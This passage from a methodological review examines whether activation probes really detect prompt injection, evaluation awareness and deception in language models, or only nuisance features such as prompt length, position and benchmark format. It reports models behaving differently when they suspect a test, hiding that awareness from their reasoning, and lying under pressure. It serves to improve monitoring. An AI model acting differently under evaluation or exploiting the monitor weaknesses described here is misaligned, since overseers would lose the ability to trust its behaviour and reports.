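| Tool output | 0.771 (0.630 to 0.902) | 1.0 | 1.000 |

The last column shows results for a logistic regression on four numbers: the step number, the number of steps in the task, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt is than the clean version of the same step. The fourth number is 0 for every clean step and positive for every text injection, so it separates them perfectly. A real monitor couldn't use this number because it would need a clean copy of each prompt. The text tests therefore contain a perfect shortcut, but this doesn't show that the probes used it, and their much lower scores suggest that they didn't use it fully.

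Comparing the attacks with harmless text of similar length is more informative about the text probes. Their AUROCs fell to 0.355 and 0.362, or a d' of about −0.5, so they usually ranked the harmless text above the attack. The lengths matched only approximately, and one of the two intervals includes 0.5, which is chance level.

Length can't explain the result for banners, which add almost no tokens. Li and colleagues made matched controls for the banners by placing a different banner in the same position on the same screenshot, with the same font and colour. They scored these controls without retraining the probe.

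| Content of the control banner | Control against clean steps, AUROC | Attack against control, AUROC | d' (95% interval) | Pairs in which the attack scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 | 0.0 (−0.6 to 0.5) | 11 of 20 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.6) | 18 of 20 |
| Blank box | 0.691 | 0.990 | 3.3 (2.7 and up) | 20 of 20 |

The probe distinguishes attack banners from blank boxes. Scrambled text scored just as high as the attacks, so that comparison provides no evidence that the attack's content affects the score. With 20 pairs, though, the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction.

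Only the comparison with harmless instructions gives some hint that the probe responds to content. The count of pairs is stronger evidence than the AUROC because both banners in a pair share a screenshot, so whatever the screenshot adds to the scores affects both. If the attack and the harmless instruction were equally likely to score higher, the attack would score higher in 18 or more of 20 independent pairs about once in 5,000 tests. But there were only five different harmless instructions, so the pairs aren't fully independent, and a peculiarity of those five could be responsible for the result. The scrambled banners also kept the attack's typography, including its punctuation and mix of capitals. A probe that responded to typography would give high scores to both the attack and the scrambled banners and lower scores to the harmless instructions, which is the pattern in the table.

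Li and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond partly to meaning. They call the analysis exploratory because they designed the controls after seeing the 0.998 result and used the same test set. They would still accept the claim that the probe distinguishes clean screenshots from screenshots with this kind of banner. In another test, a probe they trained on both kinds of text injection had an AUROC of 0.512 on banners. A general representation of malicious instructions should have transferred better, although the text probes were weak to begin with.

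### Activations before and after reading a document

TaskTracker, an earlier method, uses each conversation as its own control. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) record a model's activations twice, once after it reads only the user's request and once after it also reads a retrieved document. Both times, they add a prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and they record the activations at the last token. A logistic regression then classifies the difference between the two recordings.

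The subtraction removes much of what the user's request contributes, because the request is in both recordings, but it leaves what the document contributes, such as its length, a change of topic or the presence of a question. The best linear probes on the differences between recordings reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models, including on kinds of attack absent from training. However, they could be responding to length, topic changes or questions, because ordinary documents and documents with an inserted task differ in all of these ways.

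Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also tried a matched control, on the model Phi-3 3.8B. The injected documents told the model to answer a question about the paragraph the user had asked about. The clean documents contained the same question as ordinary prose, introduced by words like "you may be wondering" and followed by its answer. At layer 7, the AUROC fell from 0.997 on the main test to 0.577, so d' fell from 3.9 to 0.3. At layer 23, the AUROC was 0.997, almost unchanged from the main test. The probe at layer 7 could barely tell an instruction from a mention, but the main test gave no reason to prefer layer 23. One difference between the classes remained, because every injection began with the same phrase asking the model to answer.

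In another experiment, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 chat logs, which are full of instructions meant for someone else. A second type of detector measured how far the model's state had moved from the user's request. The average distance was 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for injected ones. For the chat logs, it was 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation, but 0.54 when the prompt strongly emphasised ignoring any instructions in the text. The logs were the same both times, so the detector responds to how the model handles text as well as to the text itself. They still say it is unclear what the activations capture, and that the success of early layers may point to structural features rather than meaning.

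Some later probes use a single recording of the model's activations instead of subtracting one recording from another. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes PIShield, a 2025 detector that classifies the activations at the last token of the prompt. Dong and colleagues do much the same at each turn of an agent's run. Without the subtraction, the score can also depend on how far the conversation has progressed.

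### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath measured that effect in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the usual training data, the cases are moments just after an agent reads an injection, and the non-cases are other moments in the same attacked runs. A logistic regression that used no activations, only seven numbers such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this data.

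Each attack had two matched controls. A *clean twin* is the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. A *harmless look-alike* keeps the attack's formatted block but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. The standard probe's median AUROC across six open models was 0.99 in the usual test but 0.87 against clean twins, which corresponds to a fall in d' from 3.3 to 1.6.

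They then added attacks without special formatting to the training data, along with twins, look-alikes and other moments from clean runs. The table gives the share of each kind of input that the probes flagged at the default threshold. The d' and c values compare plain-text attacks with clean twins. These values are approximate because each rate is a separate median over the six models.

| Probe | Plain-text attacks | Clean twins | Look-alikes | d' | c |
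|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 98% | 80% | 98% | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Better classifier, standard data | 97% | 59% | 95% | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| Same classifier, matched data | 96% | 17% | 11% | 2.7 | −0.4 |

The standard probe responds to twins as the hypothetical probe responds to long outputs. The stage of the conversation raises the scores of both attacks and twins, so most of both exceed the threshold, and c is strongly negative. Matched training data moved c towards zero and raised d'. The look-alikes did most to stop false alarms on formatting, while the twins did more to correct for position. Adding only one of the two left much of the problem that the other addressed.

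In applications new to the probe, it still flagged few twins (6%), but it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks. Its d' was 1.8 and its c was +0.7, so it had lost some sensitivity and its threshold had become strict.

The probe may still rely on other shortcuts. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application, and a probe could learn to recognise it. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the training format. Each new nuisance feature may therefore need its own controls.

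In an earlier, more optimistic reply to the study of web pages, Dong and colleagues found that the gap between training and test AUROC narrows as the training set grows, and that a probe trained on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks. This is good evidence that the probes don't rely on quirks of a small training set, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on features such as position, which can accompany injections in both the training and the test data. Kale and Vishwanath used the same training procedure for their standard probe. Its AUROC of 0.87 against twins shows that it responds to injections, but much less than the usual test suggests.

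Dong and colleagues also tested 128 descriptions of what their probes might track, by asking the models about each one and comparing the answers with the probe scores. The statement that a prompt-injection risk is present ranked between 3rd and 87th across the eight models. The best match for Qwen3-8B was the statement that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond, which would also be true of some harmless text.

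### Whether an injection is present or succeeds

The labels for all the probes so far record whether an injection is present. An operator may care more about whether the model will follow the injection, and a probe can be good at detecting injections but poor at predicting this. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that their detector gave similar distances for injections that models followed and those they ignored.

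In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect whether an injection was present and another to detect whether it succeeded. The probes' features measure how a model's attention is divided between the developer's instruction and the data it has to process. Across six models and four tasks, the presence probe separated attacks from clean inputs with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score separated successful attacks from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.707 (d' = 0.8), compared with 0.953 (d' = 2.4) for the probe trained on success.

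One of their tests shows that the same flags can score differently depending on whether the label is the presence of an injection or its success. On a sentiment task with Qwen3-8B and the plainest prompt, 178 of 500 attacks succeeded. A rule that rejects every input flagged by the presence probe rejected all 500. This made it a perfect detector of injections, but as a detector of successful injections it had a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its d' was 0. A rule that also required a flag from the success probe rejected 170 of the 178 successful attacks and 40 of the 322 that the model resisted, for a d' of about 2.85.

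The perfect presence score needs the same scrutiny as the 0.998 on web pages. It comes from comparing attacked inputs with clean ones, and the attacked inputs contain added text. Harmless added text might shift the model's attention in a similar way.

This distinction can matter a great deal even between detectors with the same AUROC. Gupta and Tembey ran five methods on 2,000 attacks per model and compared successful and unsuccessful attacks with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives results for three of the methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, including an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' exposure probe.

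| Detector | All attacks, AUROC | Successful attacks, AUROC (d') | Unsuccessful attacks, AUROC (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 (0.5) | 0.898 (1.8) |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 (2.3) | 0.691 (0.7) |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 (1.6) | 0.812 (1.3) |

PIShield and Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction, look equally good overall but detect different attacks. Overall AUROC averages a detector's AUROCs on successful and failed attacks, weighted by the share of each. Here, 40% of attacks succeed. If only 10% succeeded and each detector's AUROCs on the two groups stayed the same, PIShield would score higher overall, at 0.87 to 0.72. If 90% succeeded, Attention Tracker would score higher, at 0.92 to 0.66. A ranking of detectors may therefore reflect how often attacks on the tested model succeed.

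Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise, and therefore reject, an obvious attack, whereas a successful attack has to draw the model's attention. They acknowledge that the two groups of attacks may also differ in wording, length or source. They had replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that included an extra directive, and these made up 234 of the 569 successes on their second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. A detector that responded to the directive would seem to detect success on Gemma. But the same split between detectors appeared on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successes were such variants, so the directive can't be the whole explanation.

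Success is also harder to predict than exposure. Gupta and Tembey cite a comparison by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, where AUROCs were 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure probes and 0.825 to 0.891 for success probes. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because a model that samples its words can obey an injection on one run and refuse it on the next, even though its activations before the reply are identical. A probe that reads those activations can at best estimate the chance that the attack will succeed.

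A detector that reads the agent's later actions doesn't have this limit, but it may be too late to prevent harm. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained one on tool-call logs, with separate labels for steps an attacker had hijacked and injections the agent had resisted. The detector flagged none of 218 runs with resisted attacks, though the logs were synthetic.

A model can also recognize an attack without resisting it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns on which their probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model mentioned the risk in its reasoning but did nothing to defend against it, and in another 30.9% it didn't discuss the risk. All 634 turns count as hits if the label records only whether an injection is present, but many would mislead an operator who took a high score to mean that the model was handling the attack safely.

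Editing activations is a more direct way to test which ones affect behaviour. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) estimated directions from runs in which an agent had followed or resisted an injection, then edited activations along them. Attacks succeeded less often after edits at the injected text or just before the agent's action, while edits at random positions had little effect. The directions transferred poorly between the channels through which injections arrived, so a direction that affects behaviour may still not work as a general detector.

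## Testing whether an evaluation-awareness probe detects more than prompt format

The main nuisance feature for an evaluation-awareness probe is the layout of benchmark questions, such as four lettered options. Format is harder to control for than an injection's position in a conversation, because a model might infer from the layout that it is being tested. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the probe's scores separate tests from ordinary use when both have the same format, and whether the scores vary with the model's recognition that it is being tested.

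### Building the probes

Nguyen and colleagues wrote or collected six sets of contrasting examples and computed a mean-difference direction from each set at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which gave 480 probes. Their preferred set has 203 questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. Each question appears twice, once with an answer meaning "test" and once with an answer meaning "deployment", and the activations come from those answers. Because the two versions differ only in the answer, prompt format can't affect the direction at this stage.

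Format can affect the next step, choosing a layer. Nguyen and colleagues scored every probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), some typical of benchmarks and others of user requests. For each set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on these prompts. For the preferred set this was layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.816, or a d' of 1.3. The AUROC was 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions at the same layer. They took these results as evidence that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation.

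Another of their six sets casts doubt on that conclusion. It consists of 612 questions about whether a factual statement is true, with no mention of testing, and its best probe had an AUROC of 0.795 on the same prompts. A direction for truth did nearly as well as a direction for evaluation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) similarly reports that directions built to carry no information about evaluation recovered much of each published score. Random directions are too weak a control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly at right angles to the few directions along which prompts differ most. A better control is a direction computed in the same way from prompts on another subject.

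### How the choice of layer and threshold affects the estimates

The highest of 80 AUROCs tends to be an overestimate, because it is partly due to chance. If the probes had no sensitivity and half of the 400 prompts were tests, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of 80 independent layers would average about 0.57, so chance alone can't explain 0.816. The more serious problem is that layers differ in how strongly they respond to format, and picking the highest AUROC favours whichever layer best fits the differences between SAD's two kinds of prompt. The remedy is to choose the layer on one dataset and report the AUROC on another with different sources.

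Nguyen and colleagues also set the threshold on the SAD prompts, by maximising Youden's J (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate). Even a useless probe will have a maximum J above zero, averaging about 0.06 with 200 test and 200 deployment prompts and about 0.20 with 20 of each. The bias is therefore small here, and it doesn't affect the AUROC.

Maximising J sets a threshold that suits only the data used to choose it. With equal-width curves and a d' of 1.3, the best threshold would flag 74% of the SAD tests and 26% of the deployment prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used the same threshold on every other dataset, where a format that raises all the scores would make the probe flag more prompts of every kind, as long conversations did in the earlier example.

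*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. The best layer, the threshold and the AUROC all came from the same 400 SAD prompts. Larger models usually have more layers, so the search for the best layer has more candidates. If the layers' AUROCs varied at random around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the most extreme of 20 layers would be about 0.22 away from 0.5, and the most extreme of 80 about 0.27. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the selection effect is probably smaller than this, but it would still make evaluation awareness appear to grow with model size.

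Chaudhary and colleagues also plotted the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, which makes an AUROC of 0.3 count as much as one of 0.7. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 usually scores a deployment prompt as more test-like than a test prompt, and its d' is −0.7. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau found such a reversal in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They set a threshold for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on two benchmarks, but on a third the classes fell on the opposite sides of it, and the AUROC of the middle layers was about 0.3. Counting a reversal as awareness hides the fact that the meaning of the probe's score depends on the benchmark.

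Two further results make the power law less convincing. Qwen models did not show the increase with size, and Chaudhary and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because they suspected Qwen had seen evaluation data in training. For GPT-OSS-20B, the default chat template gave a much higher peak AUROC than two alternative templates. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reproduces both a rise and a fall with model size in a single design by changing the contrasting prompts.

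### Crossing format with context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, by Viliana Devbunova, separates format from context with four groups of prompts:

- Benchmark-format tests come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which contain exam questions and maths problems.
- Casual deployment prompts are the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with real users.
- Benchmark-format deployment prompts are ShareGPT messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
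- Casual tests are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on the first two groups, as earlier studies had done. To keep the probe from using length, she selected ShareGPT messages to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. She trained a second, paired probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label.

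The table gives the share of prompts that each probe called "evaluation" at layer 24, with d' and c calculated from those shares.

| Probe and comparison | Tests | Deployment | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, benchmark tests against casual deployment | 98.8% | 0.0% | 5.6 | +0.5 |
| Standard, benchmark format only | 98.8% | 94.5% | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Standard, casual format only | 0.0% | 0.0% | unknown | strict |
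| Paired, benchmark format only | 98.5% | 7.2% | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Paired, casual format only | 100.0% | 0.0% | at the ceiling | near 0 |

The d' of 5.6 is close to 6.6, the maximum for groups of this size, and uses the loglinear correction because one rate is 0%. When format is held constant, d' falls to 0.7, and the threshold is so loose for benchmark-format prompts that the probe flags nearly all of them. Under the earlier model of nuisance features, the score responds about seven times as strongly to format as to context.

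Layout seems to matter much more than tone. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote casual prompts in an academic style without changing their structure, the standard probe still flagged about 0% of them. At every layer reported, the probe flagged between 94.3% and 94.6% of the benchmark-format deployment prompts.

The value of 0.7 is imprecise, because small changes in rates near 100% change d' a lot. At layer 8, the probe flagged 99.8% of the benchmark tests and 94.3% of the rewritten deployment prompts, which gives a d' of 1.3. The difference between 98.8% and 99.8% is 11 of 1,076 prompts. Devbunova also didn't set aside a validation set for the standard probe. If the 98.8% comes from prompts used in training, comparing it with the rate on unseen rewrites inflates d'.

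### What rates near 0% and 100% leave open

Devbunova concludes that the standard probe mainly tracks benchmark structure. The results support this for the probe as a classifier with one threshold, but they don't show how well its raw scores rank test prompts above deployment prompts within each format.

The probe flags no prompts in casual format, so all their scores are below the threshold. Suppose casual tests scored, on average, two standard deviations higher than casual deployment prompts, but the threshold was six standard deviations above the average casual deployment prompt. The probe would then flag about 3 in every 100,000 casual tests, so the reported rate would be 0.0% despite a d' of 2.

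The rates in benchmark format are hardly more informative. An ROC curve that passes through a false-alarm rate of 94.5% and a hit rate of 98.8% can have an area anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. The d' of 0.7, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.68, depends entirely on the assumption that the probe's scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance.

Two AUROCs calculated from the standard probe's raw scores would show whether a new threshold could help. One would compare benchmark tests with benchmark-format deployment prompts, and the other would compare casual tests with casual deployment prompts. If both were close to 0.5, changing the threshold would not help the probe distinguish tests from deployment prompts. If both were high, part of the failure would lie in the threshold, and a monitoring system could fix that part by using a separate threshold for each format. Devbunova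 didn't report these AUROCs, but she has published the prompts and code needed to calculate them.

However, a single threshold can't work for both formats. This follows from the published rates, without any assumption about the curves. The probe scored 94.5% of the benchmark-format deployment prompts above the threshold and practically all the casual tests below it. A random casual test can therefore outscore a random benchmark-format deployment prompt at most 5.5% of the time, so the AUROC for these two groups is at most 0.055.

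Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran 32 tests on the same four groups of prompts, but asked the models themselves to classify them. The best AUROC was 0.622, and some models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to chance because they, too, relied on format. In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues found that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts for which the models' own answers fell below chance. This is evidence that the probes don't depend only on exact wording. It's weaker evidence that they detect awareness, since the rewrites preserved each prompt's meaning and a probe could recognise the subjects that a benchmark covers.

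### What the paired probe may have learned

The paired probe's d' of 3.6 in benchmark format shows that something in the activations besides format distinguishes the groups. Devbunova interprets this as usage context, but each group comes from a narrow set of sources. All the casual tests are from MuTual, and all the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, began as ShareGPT messages. A probe that had learned to recognise ShareGPT topics and MuTual dialogue would produce the same table.

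This explanation is plausible because the paired probe classified 100% of the casual tests as "evaluation", even though each was a single opening line from an everyday conversation, which gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. The casual tests were also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the two groups used for the standard probe. If the random split put a ShareGPT message in the training data and its rewrite in the test data, or vice versa, the probe could also have benefited from training on the same content.

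Rewriting prompts can also add features that affect the probe. In the first version of the benchmark-format deployment prompts, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer, and the standard probe flagged 55% to 70% of the prompts in that version. After Devbunova removed the answers, it flagged 94% to 95%. If she had left them in, d' in benchmark format would have been between 1.7 and 2.1 instead of about 0.7, and the effect of the added answers would have looked like sensitivity to context.

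An evaluator can test whether the paired probe is identifying the sources of its prompts by leaving some sources out of training. For instance, the probe could be trained on MuTual and ShareGPT, then scored on casual tests from another benchmark and user messages from another collection. Rewriting both the tests and the deployment prompts with a different model would remove DeepSeek-V3's style as a clue.

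### Labels based on the model's behaviour

Even a probe that passed all these checks would predict where a prompt came from, not whether the model recognised it as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to label recognition itself. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. The sign then labels each prompt, and a probe has to predict it from activations recorded before it appears.

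The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions, 14.8% of answers to real user messages from WildChat, and 2.8% of answers in an instruction-following benchmark. The last figure suggests that the model relies heavily on exam-like format. Its training could have encouraged this, because the examples with the sign came from ten benchmarks and those without it came from WildChat. But format isn't the whole explanation, because the rate on the same MMLU questions fell to 0.1% when the system prompt told the model that nobody was evaluating it.

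Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes. Four were mean-difference directions from prompts that explicitly describe a test or a real conversation, and six were trained on passages where the original Qwen model had written that it might be facing a test. They chose the layers using labels from the original model, not the section sign, so the selection couldn't inflate the results. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the sign just before the model starts to reason.

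| Prompts | Best of the ten probes | Direction from 16 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with artificial details) | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The median of 0.661 corresponds to a d' of 0.6. Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions with the same choice of layers. The 95th percentile of the neutral directions' AUROCs was 0.692, higher than the best probe's AUROC. They repeated the comparison at ten other positions in the text. Of the resulting 110 combinations of probe and position, eight exceeded the 95th percentile for neutral directions, and we would expect five or six to do so by chance.

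BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so the high values for BBH are not evidence of awareness. The value of 0.794 for WildChat is more interesting, because all the prompts come from one source and the 95% interval is 0.763 to 0.826. But some users paste in exam questions, and a probe that responded to exam-like wording would predict the sign because the model relies on the same wording.

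The system prompts offer a way to separate these explanations. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the section sign on MMLU, but telling it that an enterprise customer was using it left the rate at 98.3%. Because both sentences change the text but only the first changes the model's behaviour, the scores of a probe for awareness should fall sharply after the first and hardly at all after the second. The AUROCs that Donnelly and colleagues report don't test this, because they compare prompts under the same system prompt.

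Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, use a different behavioural label, the use of Python type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds). Their models learned to write type hints more often in tests than in deployment. After the researchers removed every detected mention of evaluation from one model's reasoning, a 7.0% gap in type-hint use remained. In a smaller replication with Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3%. Testing a probe against labels from several kinds of behaviour would show whether its failure on the section sign is specific to that sign.

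### Comparing probe scores with what models write

Heidari and colleagues studied six ordinary models, using what each model wrote as evidence of whether it recognized a test. Their probes separated prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from WildChat messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. As they acknowledge, the two sources also differ in topic, style and length. GPT-5.4 then rated the models' responses to 1,000 MASK prompts, three per prompt, for how clearly they showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses got the lowest rating. The rank correlation between probe scores and ratings was at most 0.19 in absolute value at every layer.

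This correlation looks weaker than it is, because the ratings vary so little. If a share p of responses shows awareness and the rest don't, even a perfect probe can reach a rank correlation of only

√(3p(1 − p))

For Qwen3-32B, p is 5.3% and the maximum correlation is 0.39. If each response counts as one observation, the observed peak of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, or 0.26 if the correlation was negative. For Nemotron, p is 0.17% and the maximum is 0.07, so we could learn almost nothing about the probe from a low correlation.

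The comparison with random directions is a better reason to doubt the probes. On Qwen3-32B, the highest correlation for a random direction was 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67. In four of the six models, the random directions did better than the probe. As with the section sign, the probes predict individual cases little or no better than directions unrelated to evaluation.

Both studies also found that adding a probe's direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour. The 16-pair direction predicted the section sign no better than chance, but adding it raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. Subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A successful steering experiment is therefore not enough to validate a detector, because pushing activations far along a direction can produce a behaviour that natural variation along it doesn't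 predict.

### Whether models recognise safety benchmarks as tests

Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified most prompts in four deception benchmarks as tests, and they warned that models may easily recognise such evaluations. Devbunova's probes flagged none of the prompts in two sets of harmful requests.

| Source of the verdict | Safety prompts | Share treated as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Nguyen and colleagues | Incentives to lie | 37% |
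| Same probe | Role-play | 81% |
| Same probe | Deliberate underperformance | 94% |
| Same probe | Insider trading | 100% |
| Both of Devbunova's probes | AdvBench and HarmBench | 0% |
| Section sign of Donnelly and colleagues | HarmBench | 5% |

These figures don't directly contradict each other, because the two probe studies share no set of prompts and use different models and thresholds. Both results could occur if the probes respond to format. HarmBench and AdvBench mostly contain short, direct requests that resemble casual messages, while the deception benchmarks use long scripted scenarios or multiple-choice questions. Devbunova's standard probe flagged no casual tests either, so its 0% on harmful requests doesn't show that the model takes them for real use. The paired probe's 0% is more informative because that probe did flag casual tests, but all of those tests came from MuTual.

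The 37% for the first benchmark in the table is only modestly higher than the probe's false alarm rate on SAD's deployment prompts, if that rate is about 26%, as the equal-width calculation suggests. The other three rates are much higher, but to interpret them an evaluator would need the flag rate for real conversations of the same kind, such as users' own role-play requests and long agent transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues instead used Alpaca, a set of short instructions, as their control.

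In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) measured how much rewriting prompts can change these rates. They applied the same probe and threshold to the 371 role-play prompts and classified 85% as tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rewrote each prompt in a conversational style seven times, and the researchers kept the version the probe scored as most like deployment. The share classified as tests fell to 74%, while random edits left it at 85%. Style therefore affects the score, although the rewrites sometimes also changed the task. In one example, an instruction to play a scheming employee became a request for advice from such an employee.

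The section sign is the only measure in the table that comes from a model's behaviour. It suggests that one model rarely treats direct harmful requests as tests, but it may undercount. On HarmBench, the original Qwen model mentioned in 14.0% of its reasoning traces that the user might be evaluating it, but across all the benchmarks, prompts that drew such remarks were slightly less likely than others to get the section sign. The model organism seems to have learned to react more to exam-like questions than to suspicious requests. The 5% and the high flag rates for deception benchmarks are therefore both weak evidence about whether models recognise safety tests.

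## Testing whether a deception probe tracks what the model believes

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be lying or mistaken, and the transcript looks the same either way. Anyone evaluating a deception probe therefore needs evidence of the model's belief that doesn't come from the probe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

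Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may also have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat the words without holding any belief about them. The three researchers surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed their supposed lies were false.

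### Three kinds of evidence for belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- Context: the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result.
- Neutral elicitation: the model denies the statement under some pressure or incentive, but asserts it once the pressure is gone and everything else stays the same.
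- Training: the model predicts a training corpus well, and it could do so only by absorbing the statement as true.

A falsehood that contradicts the context can be recognised from the transcript alone, so the same label applies to every model. All other knowing falsehoods are called *introspective*, because labelling them requires knowledge of the particular model.

Each kind of evidence about what a model believes can mislead. A model may overlook a line in a long tool result and make an honest mistake. Pressure may change a model's mind instead of making it lie. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept exam questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. A model that switches may trust the hint. They avoid much of this problem by asking the model afterwards whether it would have given the same answer without the hint.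 If the model switched, "yes" is false even if the hint persuaded it.

A model's training is the weakest evidence of what it believes, unless the belief also shows up in new situations. Cooney and colleagues trained model organisms to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing it. They then gave them tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on one base model acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those built on another did so in 78%. An older organism, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

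Cooney and colleagues also point out that showing a model secretly holds a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method already detects. They selected lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief, which favours any detector that reads the reasoning.

### How honest errors lower the measured d'

Take probe A from the first section, which flags 90% of cases and 5% of non-cases. Suppose that a share m of the statements labelled as lies are honest errors, and that the probe scores these like any other honest statement. The measured hit rate is then

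(1 − m) × 90% + m × 5%

| Honest errors among the labelled lies | Measured hit rate | d' | c | AUROC | d' from the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.9 | +0.2 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 82% | 2.5 | +0.4 | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 73% | 2.3 | +0.5 | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 56% | 1.8 | +0.7 | 0.79 | 1.1 |

The probe and its threshold are the same in every row, but bad labels make the probe look less sensitive and its threshold look stricter. The two estimates of d' also diverge, because the labelled lies consist of two groups that score differently, so their scores no longer form a single bell curve.

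If a share n of the statements labelled honest are really lies, the AUROC shrinks further towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − m − n) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, may contain errors on this scale. In one of its seven datasets, Harm-Pressure Choice, models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under a harmless framing. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct for Llama-3.3-70B. It flagged the labels of 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest responses as wrong. If every flagged label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.77 on this data, or a d' of 1.0. The checking model makes mistakes too, and Cooney and colleagues say they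 are uncertain how much the errors matter.

Results for another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, are compatible with noisy labels. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for this model on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. The AUROC was 1.00 on a dataset in which the model pretends to be something else, such as a human, but 0.75 to 0.82 on Harm-Pressure Choice.

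### The FIBS data and probes

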